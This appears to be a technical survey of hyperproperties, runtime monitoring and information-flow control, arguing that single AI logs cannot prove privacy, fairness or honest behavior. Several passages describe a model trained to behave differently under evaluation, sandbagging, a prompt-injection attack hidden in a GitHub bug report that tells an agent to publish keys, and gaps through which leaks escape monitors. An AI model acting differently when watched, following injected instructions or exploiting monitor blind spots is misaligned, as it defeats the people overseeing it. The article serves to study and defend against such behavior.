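# Runtime Monitoring of Hyperproperties and the Limits of Auditing AI from a Single Log

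## Runs, logs and requirements that compare runs

Runtime monitoring means checking a computer system against a requirement while it runs, or afterwards from the records it leaves. The program that does this, called a monitor, usually looks at one execution at a time. That is enough for many requirements, such as a rule that the system must not write to files it has no right to touch. Other requirements concern how executions compare. One example is "The answer must not depend on another customer's data", because a single answer does not show what the answer would have been if that data had been different. Computer scientists call such a requirement a hyperproperty. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider of Cornell University coined the word in 2008, and their longer account, *Hyperproperties* (2009), remains the usual source for the definitions.

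### Single runs and sets of runs

A run, or trace, is one execution of a system, represented as a sequence of events. For an AI assistant, a run might be one conversation in which a user asks a question, the model calls a tool, the tool returns a result, and the model replies. Clarkson and Schneider treat a system as the set of all runs it can produce, including those it has not produced yet. For convenience, they make every run infinite by repeating its last state. A log is the stored record of one or more runs. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on record-keeping law, current AI logs typically contain inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. A run also includes anything the logger skips, such as the contents of another customer's account at that moment.

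A trace property is a requirement that each run meets or breaks on its own. Formally, it is a set P of acceptable runs, and a system with the set of runs T satisfies it when every run in T is also in P (T ⊆ P). Clarkson and Schneider's example is a ban on writing to the network after reading from a file, which can be checked for each run without looking at any other.

A hyperproperty is a set H of sets of runs, in effect a list of acceptable systems, and T satisfies it when T ∈ H. Clarkson and Schneider show how this differs from a trace property with response times. Requiring a mean response time under one second in each execution is a trace property, but requiring it over all executions is not, since a very slow run is then acceptable if enough other runs are quick. Every trace property P also counts as a hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of P, so the interesting cases are the hyperproperties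 that no choice of P can express.

Monitors work best on safety properties, which forbid some "bad thing". The bad thing must occur within a finite time, and no later event can undo it. For example, a system cannot unsend a card number it has sent to a stranger. "Every request eventually gets a response" is also a trace property, but it is not a safety property, because a response may still come however long the log has gone without one.

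For hyperproperties, Clarkson and Schneider let the bad thing be a finite set of finite runs instead of one run. If k runs are always enough to show a violation, the requirement is k-safety. Ordinary safety is the case k = 1. For 2-safety, showing a violation takes at most two runs, and two runs that prove one together, though neither does alone, form a witness pair. As an example with larger k, suppose a system splits a secret into k shares, any k − 1 of which are useless, and each run may output one share. "The system never gives away all k shares" is then k-safety. If the number of shares has no upper limit, the requirement is still a safety hyperproperty, but no fixed k covers it.

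Clarkson and Schneider also proved that any k-safety requirement on a system can be converted into an ordinary safety requirement on k copies of the system running side by side. The k runs are treated as one combined run, so single-run methods apply. Much of the practical work on hyperproperties uses this conversion, but it requires someone to supply the other copies.

### Reading the formulas

*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL, a logic whose notation most of the later literature uses. It extends linear-time temporal logic (LTL), in which engineers write requirements on a single run with operators such as G ("at every step from now on") and F ("at some step, now or later"). HyperLTL adds names for runs, so that ∀π means "for all runs π", ∃π means "there exists a run π", and o_π is the value of o in run π. The runs here are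 all those the system can produce, logged or not.

A small case from Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, shows the notation at work. Take the requirement that any two runs agree on when some event a happens:

`∀π. ∀π′. G (a_π ↔ a_π′)`

In one run of five steps, a is true at steps 1 and 4. In another, it is true at steps 1, 2 and 5. The two runs therefore disagree at steps 2, 4 and 5. A single disagreement violates the requirement, whatever else the system does. HyperLTL uses only statements that are true or false at each step, so an equation such as o_π = o_π′ is shorthand for "every such statement about o matches in the two runs".

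### Privacy, fairness and concealed behavior

Take first an assistant that serves customers A and B from shared machinery. It must give A the same answer whatever B's stored data are. Write a for what A supplies at the start of a run and o for what A gets to see:

`∀π. ∀π′. (a_π = a_π′) → G (o_π = o_π′)`

The formula requires that in any two runs where A supplies the same thing, A sees the same thing throughout. B's data appear nowhere in the formula, so they may differ between the two runs in any way. The output then depends only on A's own input and, as Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025) explain in *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information*, cannot leak the secret. In a conversation with many turns, A's later questions may differ between the runs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2008), the original version of the theory, handles this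 step by step, requiring the next output to match as long as everything visible so far has matched.

Assistants often have to share some private information. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant whose user has agreed to share when they are free, but not why they are busy. The paper's formula compares only runs in which the free and busy slots are identical. If the assistant offers different slots depending on whether a busy block is a confidential job interview or an ordinary meeting, it has leaked the reason, even though each message is acceptable on its own. Someone has to decide what the assistant's purpose permits it to share and which differences in the output matter, and Pandey and colleagues concede that this can take considerable human judgment in realistic workflows.

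The fairness example has the same shape. Two applicants who differ only in a protected trait, such as race or sex, must get the same decision. Let x be everything in the application except the protected trait, and d the decision:

`∀π. ∀π′. (x_π = x_π′) → G (d_π = d_π′)`

*Fairify* (2022), a method for verifying neural networks, calls this individual fairness and illustrates it with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. If two people share occupation, age and marital status, differ in race, and get different predictions, the model is unfair. The method looks for such pairs by encoding two copies of the network and checking whether their outputs can differ. *CertiFair* (2022) explicitly links individual fairness to hyperproperties, because a counterexample requires a pair of inputs.

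This is a narrow idea of fairness. A lender that turns down everyone from one neighborhood passes, even if nearly everyone there is of one race, because the requirement only compares applicants from the same neighborhood. Group fairness instead compares averages between groups and behaves more like the mean response time.

For concealed behavior, the system must act the same whether or not it is told that it is being tested. Let t be the task, without any notice of a test, and c the system's conduct:

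`∀π. ∀π′. (t_π = t_π′) → G (c_π = c_π′)`

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a harmless example of the difficulty. Researchers trained a model to include type hints in its Python code during evaluation and to leave them out in deployment. Type hints are optional notes on what kind of value a variable holds. Both styles are ordinary Python, so nobody reading just one of the model's programs would see anything odd.

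The formula varies the notice, which an auditor can control, but not what the model believes. A model may guess that it is in a test without being told, and asking it afterwards does not reveal whether it recognized the test while it was working.

In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) classifies leaks between customers, evaluation awareness and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) as 2-safety hyperproperties. Individual fairness, as formulated above, is also a 2-safety hyperproperty.

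### Two short logs

Compare all this with the rule "never send a card number", in which card is true at any step where the system sends one:

`∀π. G ¬card_π`

The formula has only one run variable. Suppose that A and B are rival designers who use the same assistant, and that A asks it for pricing advice on two occasions. Suppose also that the logger records B's stored price.

| Event | Log 1 | Log 2 |
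|---|---|---|
| 1 | A asks: "What should I charge for a logo?" | A asks: "What should I charge for a logo?" |
| 2 | Shared store holds B's price: $300 | Shared store holds B's price: $600 |
| 3 | Assistant reads a public price guide: $250 to $700 | Assistant reads a public price guide: $250 to $700 |
| 4 | Assistant answers: "$280" | Assistant answers: "$580" |

Log 1 is enough to check the card-number rule for its own run. None of its four events contains a card number, so that run followed the rule, whatever Log 2 contains. This does not prove that the assistant never sends card numbers, which is a claim about every run the system can produce. If event 4 had contained a card number, Log 1 alone would have shown that the system violates the rule.

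Log 1 alone cannot show whether the assistant meets the privacy requirement. The $280 it recommends is within the public range and does not repeat any of B's data. An assistant that never looks at B's data and always recommends $280 would produce exactly this log, and so would one that looks up B's price and undercuts it by $20. Recording event 2 does not help, because that line would be the same for both assistants. Logs 1 and 2 together are a witness pair, because A's question and the guide are the same in both, but the advice changes along with B's price.

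That verdict depends on a literal reading of the formula, which does not allow for chance variation. A language model that picks its words partly at random could quote two different prices without leaking anything. Pandey and colleagues argue that the sensible requirement for such systems is that the secret not affect the probabilities of the answers.

### Matching outputs and matching runs

All three examples rest on noninterference, an older requirement that secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider can see. Security researchers first stated it for deterministic systems, where the inputs determine the run. Clarkson and Schneider write that original version as the claim that for every run, there is another with the secret inputs removed and the same visible events. In a deterministic system that accepts every input, only one run can fit that description, so looking for a match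 means comparing two runs. Their 2008 paper therefore gives a pair of runs as the "bad thing".

Once a system can do several things on the same input, the two readings come apart. The "for all, for all" reading, which the three formulas above follow, has the name observational determinism: to anyone who cannot see the secrets, the system looks deterministic. The other reading keeps the claim of existence. Its best-known form is generalized noninterference, which Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, writes, for secret input h, public input l and output o, essentially as:

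`∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″. G (h_π = h_π″ ∧ l_π′ = l_π″ ∧ o_π′ = o_π″)`

For every two runs of the system, there must exist a third that combines the secrets of the first with the visible behavior of the second. An outsider who sees an output then cannot rule out any value of the secret. A formula that switches from "for all" to "there exists", or back, has a quantifier alternation.

Clarkson and Schneider consider a program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, without specifying how it chooses. The program satisfies generalized noninterference, since both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, but it violates observational determinism, since two runs with the same public input can differ. Which verdict is better depends on how the program chooses. In *Observational Determinism for Concurrent Program Security*, Zdancewic and Myers (2003) discuss a similar program that makes its three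 assignments in parallel. If the scheduler tends to run the assignment of the secret last, the final value is usually the secret, and an attacker who observes enough runs will learn it. They prefer observational determinism for this reason, although it also rules out a program that just outputs the result of a fair coin flip.

The same choice comes up with concealed behavior. An existence version would require that anything the system does under a test notice, it could also have done without one, and vice versa. A model that cuts corners in 1% of tests and 60% of real jobs satisfies this requirement.

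A log contains only some of a system's runs. Clarkson and Schneider show that removing runs from a system cannot break observational determinism but can break generalized noninterference, because the third run it requires may be among those removed. Two logged runs that violate observational determinism therefore remain a violation however many runs are added to the log, but a missing third run may simply not have been recorded yet. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) concludes that requirements with a quantifier alternation cannot in general be monitored without further knowledge of the system.

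With either version, the auditor must still decide what an outsider can see. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues give an example of a program that counts a secret number down to zero and prints nothing. The program satisfies observational determinism, but anyone who times it can estimate the number. If customers can time an assistant's replies, response time belongs in o.

### Two meanings of "a single log"

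"A single log" can mean the record of one run or one file containing the records of thousands of runs. The EU's AI Act is closer to the second meaning. Its text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk systems to allow "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes an even broader record, a single tamper-evident ledger for events from fine-tuning, deployment and monitoring. Here "single log" means the record of one run unless the sentence clearly refers to the file.

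The proofs that one run cannot settle a two-run requirement do not apply to the file. It may well contain a witness pair, but it may also contain none. Two stored runs are useful for the privacy example only if A supplied the same input in both while B's data differed, and nothing about ordinary traffic makes such a pair likely. An auditor who needs the missing run has to produce it by running the system again with B's data changed and everything else held fixed. This is called replay, and it requires access to the system as well as its logs.

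## Proofs about one run: what a single log can and cannot establish

In Log 1 of the pricing example, the assistant recommends $280 while B's stored price is $300. An assistant that ignores B's data could have produced this log, and so could one that undercuts B by $20. It follows that no monitor, however clever, can tell from Log 1 alone whether the assistant meets the privacy requirement. The proof takes three steps:

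1. A single-run monitor works out its verdict from the log. It may be a short script or a large language model, but if it gets the same log from two different systems, it has no basis for treating them differently.
2. Of the two assistants that can produce Log 1, one meets the requirement and the other violates it.
3. The monitor therefore gives both assistants the same verdict. "Satisfied" is wrong for the one that undercuts, and "violated" is wrong for the one that does not. Only "unknown" is right for both.

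This is an indistinguishability argument, and it still applies when the log is more detailed. If the logger also recorded every database read, the log would show the undercutting assistant reading B's price. But an assistant that leaks nothing, because it reads B's price and then ignores it, would leave the same record.

Le Guernic, Banerjee and colleagues, in *Automata-based Confidentiality Monitoring*, make the point with two one-line programs:

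`(a) if h then x := 1 else skip`

`(b) if h then skip else skip`

Here h is a secret, the public can see x, and `skip` does nothing. When h is false, both programs test h and then do nothing, so the records of what they executed are identical. Yet program (a) leaks h, because if x starts at 0, the final value of x reveals h, while program (b) cannot leak because it never uses x. The paper cites the cybernetician Ross Ashby, who held that the information a message carries depends on which other messages were possible.

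The argument applies only to verdicts that are right every time, so an auditor may still find it suspicious that $280 is just below B's price. How suspicious it is depends on how often an honest assistant would arrive at such a number, which is a fact about other runs.

### McLean's proof and Schneider's execution monitors

Security researchers knew of this limit long before there were AI agents. McLean (1994) proved in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* that a family of confidentiality requirements are not trace properties. They require other possible runs to exist, so that whatever ordinary users see is compatible with anything that users with access to secrets might have done.

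If this requirement were a trace property, there would be a set P of acceptable runs, and a system would meet the requirement exactly when all its runs were in P. The system that can produce every conceivable run meets the requirement, since anything can happen in it alongside anything else, so P must contain every conceivable run. But then a system whose only runs are those that repeat each secret input to ordinary users one step later would also count as acceptable, even though it leaks everything. The requirement therefore cannot be a trace property. McLean credits Jim Gray with first pointing this out.

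The proof depends on removing runs, which can never break a "for all, for all" requirement such as observational determinism. For such requirements, the proof has to add a run instead, as the calendar example below shows.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that execution monitors can enforce only safety properties. An execution monitor watches the steps of one execution and stops the system when it is about to break a policy. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. Such a monitor must evaluate each execution by itself, because it has no others to compare. It also cannot rely on later events to correct a violation, so if it rejects the beginning of an execution, it must reject every continuation. Finally, if it rejects an execution, it must do so after a finite number of steps. A policy that fits these constraints is a safety property.

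Access control meets the constraints. "Nobody waits forever for a resource" does not, because any wait might still end, although "nobody waits longer than a fixed number of seconds" does. Information flow fails the first constraint because whether x influenced y in one execution depends partly on the values y takes in others. Schneider's result does not cover compilers, theorem provers and other tools that work from a description of the whole system, and he left open how much more they could do.

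Schneider also described a way around the limit. A monitor can enforce a stricter policy that prevents all information flow but also forbids some harmless behavior, such as a ban on sending messages after reading a file. His monitor for this ban starts in a "no file read" state and moves to "file read" at the first read, after which it accepts any step except a send. One run is enough to check this rule, and a system that obeys it cannot send out what it has read. The rule also blocks harmless messages, such as a thank-you note sent after opening a file, and the strictest policy of this kind would prevent every leak by forbidding every execution.

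### The calendar and the hidden reason

Pandey and colleagues apply these results to AI agents, where the usual safeguard is a guard that approves or refuses each tool call. They say openly that the ingredients are classical. Their scheduling assistant may share when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. For any two runs t and t′, the requirement is:

`low(t) = low(t′) ∧ D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)) → α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))`

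Here `low` is the declared task and other non-secret input, `hi` is the private context the assistant may read, and `obs` is what the assistant discloses. D picks out the part of the private context the user has agreed to share, in this case which slots are free. α picks out the parts of the disclosure that are relevant to the policy, such as the slots offered, any reason given and the recipient.

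| | Run a | Run b |
|---|---|---|
| Free slots | 10 and 11 | 10 and 11 |
| Hidden reason for a busy slot | Ordinary meeting | Confidential interview |
| Slot offered | 10 | 11 |

In both runs, the assistant collects the calendar data, aggregates them and reports a proposal. Each time it offers a free slot and gives no reason, so a guard that checks one action at a time finds no violation. Together, the two runs violate the requirement, because the offer changes with the hidden reason even though everything the user agreed to share is the same. A colleague who had noticed the pattern could learn about the interview from an offer of slot 11.

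The paper's main theorem starts from a system that can produce only one run, t. The formula then compares t with itself, and because t equals itself, the system meets the requirement whatever t contains. A single-run monitor that never raises a false alarm therefore cannot flag t. Since t could be any run, such a monitor never flags anything, so a single-run monitor that catches even one real violation must also flag a run that is compliant on its own.

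The same result holds for realistic assistants, so it stands even if nobody would deploy an assistant that has only one run. An assistant that always offers the last free slot can handle any calendar, ignores reasons and produces run b. One that always offers the first free slot produces run a. Each run therefore has an innocent explanation, and a monitor that flags either one will sooner or later accuse an innocent assistant. The two runs together have no innocent explanation, at least for a deterministic assistant.

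The theorem applies only if the choice of D and α is what Pandey and colleagues call "residual-nondegenerate", meaning that there are two finite runs that agree on `low` and on `D(hi)` but differ in `α(obs)`, as runs a and b do. They prove that the requirement is then 2-safety and that no trace property can express it. A system containing only run a meets the requirement, and so does one containing only run b. A trace property that accepted both systems would have to include both runs, so it would also accept the system containing the two together, which violates the requirement. If there is no such pair, for example because α discards the whole disclosure, every system meets the requirement and there is nothing to monitor.

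In practice, an agent must also obey single-run rules, such as limits on what the user has consented to share. A second theorem shows that the combined policy is still relational if two runs like a and b exist among those that obey the single-run rules. If no such pair exists, checking each run separately is enough.

One remedy is to add a rule to the policy that the assistant must always offer the first free slot, in a standard message to whoever asked. Any two runs that obey this rule and have the same free slots then produce the same offer, so the hidden reason cannot affect it. One log is enough to catch a breach. Run b, for example, breaks the rule because slot 10 was free. Similarly, a lender could commit to a formula that leaves out protected traits, so that an auditor could recompute each decision from its record. The rule does make the assistant less flexible. When slot 10 is free,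 it can no longer offer slot 11 instead, even if its user dislikes early meetings.

Language models choose partly at random, so for them the requirement concerns the probabilities of the offers, and one run cannot show whether it is met either. Suppose one assistant always chooses between slots 10 and 11 by tossing a fair coin. Another does the same when there is no interview, but offers slot 11 nine times out of ten when there is one. Both can produce run b. Pandey and colleagues prove the general case with the same kind of construction. Comparing many runs gives statistical evidence, and the number of runs needed depends on how far apart the probabilities are, as measured by total variation distance.

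According to the paper, an auditor who wants to detect such violations has three options: accept false alarms, test the agent offline with different private contexts, or compare runs during operation. Having the assistant write its proposal from the free and busy slots alone prevents the violations, because a proposal written without access to the reasons cannot depend on them. Pandey and colleagues say this requires an extra execution and gives up whatever use the assistant could have made of the rest of the calendar.

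### What one run can still prove

A single log is enough to prove that a system has broken a trace property. Pandey and colleagues list several that matter for agents: an agent must keep to the user's task, keep untrusted sources from feeding into certain outputs, stay within the user's consent, and have delegated authority revalidated before using it. Each violation shows up at a definite point in a run, though the monitor must remember earlier steps to detect some of them. For example, two disclosures may each be within the user's consent but together exceed it. The monitor can catch this from one run by keeping a running total.

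The log also has to contain the relevant facts. If it records that the assistant sent a message but not to whom, it cannot show that the message went to the wrong person.

Some leaks are obvious from one run. Suppose the assistant writes, "I can do 11, but I have a job interview at 9." This run alone proves that the assistant broke the rule "never say why a slot is busy". It does not prove a violation of the two-run requirement, since an assistant that mentioned an interview to everyone, whether or not there was one, would satisfy that requirement. The distinction matters more when the secret is short. If the pricing assistant had recommended exactly $300, that could have been a coincidence, but another customer's sixteen-digit card number could hardly appear by chance. An auditor therefore has good reason to write direct rules against stating secrets, in addition to the relational requirement.

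A monitor can establish more from one run if it also has access to the system's code. Le Guernic and colleagues designed a monitor that follows one execution but also has partial access to the program, including the branches that the execution did not take. It keeps a list of the variables whose values might have differed if the secrets had been different. When h is false, program (a) skips the assignment to x, but the monitor still adds x to the list because the other branch would have changed it. If the program then tries to print x, the monitor replaces the value with a default message. In program (b), neither branch changes x, so x stays off the list and the program may print it. The two programs have identical records of executed commands, but the monitor treats them differently because it also has the code.

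Le Guernic and colleagues prove that this monitor is sound: any execution it allows to finish, after whatever edits it makes, is free of the kinds of leak they model, which do not include timing leaks. The monitor sometimes interferes unnecessarily. For example, it puts x on the list for the program `if h then x := 1 else x := 1`, although x is always 1 at the end. It also needs a program whose branches it can read, and a language model has no line of code such as "if there is an interview, offer slot 11".

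### Taint tracking: following data within one run

Taint tracking also turns a question about information flow into a rule that a monitor can check on one run. Unlike Schneider's stricter policies, it does not rule out every leak. It attaches a label to sensitive data, copies the label whenever the program copies or computes with the data, and raises an alarm if labelled data reach a place they should not. For example, a phone app that reads the user's location and sends it to an advertiser would trigger the alarm.

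*Explicit Secrecy* (Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, 2016) aims to define what taint tracking guarantees. Taint trackers follow explicit flows, such as `l := h + 1`, where the value of the secret h goes into the public variable l. They ignore implicit flows, such as `if h then l := 1 else l := 0`, where l reveals h although the program only assigns it constants. Ignoring implicit flows makes the method unsound, which is a particular problem with malicious code, whose author can deliberately use them to leak secrets. But it also means the tracker does not have to work out what a program would have done on other branches, which is hard in many programming languages. Schoepe and colleagues consider this a large practical advantage, and the wide use of taint tracking supports their view.

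The guarantee, called explicit secrecy, is that a run's visible results would stay the same if the secrets changed but the sequence of data operations did not. Neither explicit secrecy nor noninterference implies the other. The `if h` example satisfies explicit secrecy but still leaks. The program "if h is 0, print h; otherwise print 0" always prints 0 and leaks nothing, but it violates explicit secrecy because it prints the labelled value h when h is 0. Taint tracking can therefore miss leaks and raise false alarms.

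For Pandey and colleagues, the calendar example is a missed leak. The assistant proposes a slot from a list of free slots that is the same in both runs. The word "interview" does not appear in the message, so there is no labelled value to follow. Tracking the influence of decisions as well would catch the leak, but only by rejecting nearly every message the assistant sends after reading the reasons.

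### Labels in AI agents

Costa, Köpf and colleagues built these labels into an agent in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Their system, Fides, is a planner, the part of an agent that decides when to call the model and when to call a tool. Each piece of data carries one label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy, so the decision to allow the call does not depend on the model's judgment. The main target is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. With suitable policies enabled, Fides stopped every such attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks.

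It guarantees explicit secrecy. Someone who sees the sequence of the agent's tool calls may still learn something from the agent's choices. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference and rejected it as too restrictive. It would essentially forbid any call that writes to a public place after any call that may read a secret. This is close to Schneider's ban on sending after reading, which would prevent an email assistant from answering mail it had read.

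A model mixes everything it reads, so Fides cannot trace precisely which inputs shaped an answer. It therefore gives the output the combined labels of all the input. In the calendar example, if the model has read the reasons for the busy slots, its proposal carries their label, and a policy that keeps the reasons from colleagues will block the proposal. This prevents the leak, but it also blocks an honest assistant that always offers the first free slot. To let that assistant work, someone has to make an exception to the policy or keep the reasons out of the model's context.

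Fides allows exceptions. The planner can leave sensitive data in a variable that the main model does not read and have a separate, isolated model answer a question about the data in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, which may be safe enough to release under a given policy. This is a sensible precaution against an attacker who wants to steal a document, but it is less help with the calendar, because the choice between slots 10 and 11 is also one bit.

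Microsoft has since added Fides, with its labels, to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). The announcement gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. An attacker files a report with hidden instructions to open a file of passwords and keys and post its contents as a public comment. Even if the model follows the instructions and reads the file, the contents carry the label "private". The tool for posting comments accepts only public material, so the software blocks the call or asks a person to approve it. A single run is enough to catch this attack because the rule concerns what the agent has read and where it is trying to write.

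Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example that involves no attacker. An assistant is answering Alex's email. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures, and another is from Marco, who is not supposed to see the figures yet. Only Alex and Priya may read Priya's message, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. Once the assistant has read both, anything it writes may go only to people allowed to read both. Alex is the only such person, so the assistant cannot reply to Marco without a person's approval. This rule prevents it from passing on the figures, but would also hold back a reply that only thanked Marco for writing.

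The labels can also miss a leak. Microsoft says that in the experimental release, a tool that a developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public. A leak of that tool's data would pass every check, and the record of those checks would show no violation. Microsoft also warns that once untrusted text enters the agent's context, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the text.

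Researchers call the extreme form of this "label explosion". *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes it as every piece of data ending up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that cautious restrictions can stop agents from finishing legitimate work, such as following instructions in outside documentation. It suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each source.

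Another approach tracks decisions as well as data. *SPA* (2026) works from an explicit plan, and each step also takes on the labels of the decisions that caused it to run. This covers implicit flows through branches written out in the plan, much as Le Guernic's monitor does for ordinary programs. For text that a model writes, SPA still has to combine the labels of all the model's inputs, so the false alarms remain.

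In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to reduce both kinds of error with an auditing tool called NeuroTaint. They point out that a rule based on paths alone will flag any agent that reads a web page and then writes a report, even if nothing sensitive passes from the page to the report. In the opposite case, an email posing as a policy update makes an agent forward later messages to an attacker, although none of the email's text appears in those messages.

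NeuroTaint analyzes a log after the run. It first checks whether the agent's call copies or paraphrases content from a suspect source. If not, it replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the model answers no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the decision.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint and Fides on 400 scenarios they wrote, half of which contained a real flow. NeuroTaint's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of flows caught, was 0.928, and Fides's was 0.522. The comparison favors NeuroTaint because the scenarios cover exactly the kinds of flow it was designed to find, whereas Fides is designed to block unsafe calls. The labels are also based on how each scenario was meant to work, so the score does not measure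 how often NeuroTaint would be right about influence that nobody planned.

NeuroTaint's test for hidden influence in effect compares two runs, only one of which took place. Under the prompt printed in the paper, the language model predicts what the agent would have done with the neutral text and gives a confidence score that is its own estimate. An auditor with access to the agent could instead give it the neutral text and record what it does.

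## Proofs about many runs: when a growing set of logs can settle a question

An auditor who records a second run can sometimes settle a question that the first left open. In the pricing example, the auditor can do this with Logs 1 and 2 if the assistant is deterministic. Real audits have thousands of logs, and more arrive every day, but whether the extra logs help depends on the form of the requirement. A finite set of logs can prove only violations for some requirements, only compliance for others, and neither for a third group.

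### What makes a verdict final

Stucki and colleagues define an observation as a finite set of finite runs, which is what an auditor has at any moment. It can grow when an existing run gets longer, for example because a customer sends another message, or when a new run is added. Formally, one observation extends another if every run in the earlier one is the beginning of some run in the later one.

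An observation permanently violates a requirement if every system whose runs extend the observation violates the requirement, and permanently satisfies it if every such system satisfies it. A requirement is monitorable if every observation has an extension that permanently satisfies or permanently violates it.

Monitorability guarantees only that a final verdict remains possible. "Never send a card number" is monitorable because, whatever the logs already contain, one more run with a card number in it would prove a violation. If the assistant never sends one, the monitor returns "unknown" indefinitely. "The assistant asks for feedback infinitely often" is not monitorable. Any finite run could continue with infinitely many requests for feedback or with none, so a finite log can't show whether the property holds.

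The definition covers every conceivable extension, including ones the system could never produce. A monitor with no information about the system cannot rule those out. Stucki and colleagues call this black-box monitoring, and the proofs below apply to this setting unless otherwise noted.

### Proof of violation, but never of compliance

The formulas for privacy, fairness and concealed behavior in the first section use only "for all" quantifiers. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, prove that no finite log can certify a requirement of this kind, unless the requirement is so weak that no runs could break it. The argument is short:

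1. Since the requirement is not trivial, some conceivable group of runs violates it. For the privacy requirement, two runs are enough: A asks the same question in both and gets different answers.
2. Take any log without a violation, however large, and add this group to it.
3. The enlarged log is a possible extension of the original, and it violates the requirement, because "for all runs" includes the new ones.
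4. The original log therefore did not permanently satisfy the requirement.

Even if B's data made no difference to A's answers in a million conversations, it could still leak in the next one. The earlier conversations may make a leak less likely, but that conclusion depends on assumptions about how the conversations came about.

But a violation is final, because no later run can remove Logs 1 and 2 from the file. *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) presents a monitor based on this idea. The monitor first checks, from the form of the requirement, whether later runs could reverse a verdict, and reports a violation only if they could not.

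Some violations take more than two runs to prove. One of Beutner and colleagues' examples involves two programs, a sender and a receiver. The sender keeps trying until its message gets through, sometimes with a delay of one step. It sees only its own attempts, and the receiver sees only arrivals. Once the message has arrived, its arrival is supposed to become common knowledge: both programs know of it, both know that both know, and so on. Write s for a step of sending, d for a delay and r for receipt, and take these four runs:

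`ssrr   ssdr   sssr   sssd`

The sender cannot tell the first run from the second, the receiver cannot tell the second from the third, and the sender cannot tell the third from the fourth, in which the message has not arrived. The message's arrival is therefore not common knowledge in the first run, but a log must contain all four runs to show this.

A finite log can refute a "for all" requirement only if violations show up in finite time. Finkbeiner and colleagues give a condition under which a refutation always remains possible. Let ψ be the part of the formula after the quantifiers, which compares k runs step by step. However k runs have begun, there must be some way to continue them that makes a violation of ψ certain:

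`∀u. ∃v. uv ∈ bad(ψ)`

Here u is a finite beginning of k runs placed side by side, v is a continuation, and bad(ψ) contains the beginnings from which ψ can no longer come out true. "Any two runs agree on a" meets the condition, because at the next step a can always be true in one run and false in the other. This weaker requirement does not:

`∀π. ∀π′. F (a_π ↔ a_π′)`

The requirement is that any two runs agree on *a* at least once. Two runs that have disagreed for a thousand steps may still agree at the next, so no finite log can refute the requirement. By the argument above, no finite log can prove it either, so it is not monitorable.

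Finkbeiner and colleagues present their condition as an exact test, but it is stricter than necessary when new runs can join the log. Suppose A asked different questions in the two runs recorded so far. The privacy formula compares only runs with the same input from A, so no continuation of these two runs can violate it, and the condition fails. But the auditor can still add two new runs like Logs 1 and 2. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* gives a test that accounts for added runs. Under this test, a nontrivial "for all" requirement is monitorable exactly when at least one finite set of runs refutes it. If such a set exists, an auditor can in principle add it to any log.

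That paper also marks the end of a finished run with a special symbol, which makes more violations provable. An unanswered request refutes "every request gets a response" only if the log shows that the conversation has ended. An audit log that does not distinguish a finished session from an interrupted one loses this evidence.

The reverse is true for requirements that use only "there exists". One run in which an assistant reveals a password proves that it can reveal one, but no number of runs without such a leak proves that it can't.

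### When the requirement calls for another run

When a property alternates quantifiers, a growing set of logs can prove neither violation nor compliance. Finkbeiner and colleagues give the example of a messaging app that should keep its user's address book secret. For every run of the app, there must be a run with an empty address book that looks the same from outside. If a logged run has no such counterpart, this doesn't prove a violation, because the counterpart may be logged later. If every logged run has a counterpart, this doesn't prove compliance, because a later run may lack one.

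Stucki and colleagues turn this into an exact theorem for requirements of the following form:

`∀π. ∃π′. G R(π, π′)`

R is a condition that compares two runs at a single step, and G requires it to hold at every step. Write v for everything true at one step of one run. The theorem uses two properties of R:

- R is reflexive if R(v, v) is true for every v, so that a run can always serve as its own partner. It is non-reflexive if R(v, v) is false for at least one v.
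- R is serial if for every v there is some v′ that makes R(v, v′) true, so that nothing a run does at one step rules out a partner.

The theorem states that the requirement is non-monitorable if and only if R is non-reflexive and serial.

Let R be "the two runs differ on a". The requirement is then that for every run there is another in which a is true exactly when it is false in the first. R is non-reflexive because no run differs from itself. It is also serial because, whether a is true or false at a step, another run can have the opposite value there. Suppose the log contains Runs 1 and 2 below, each two steps long, with 1 for "a is true" and 0 for "a is false".

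| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Satisfying extension: step 3 onward | Violating extension: step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (logged) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Run 2 (logged) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Run 3 (new) | 0 | 1 | 1 | not added |
| Run 4 (new) | 0 | 0 | 1 | not added |

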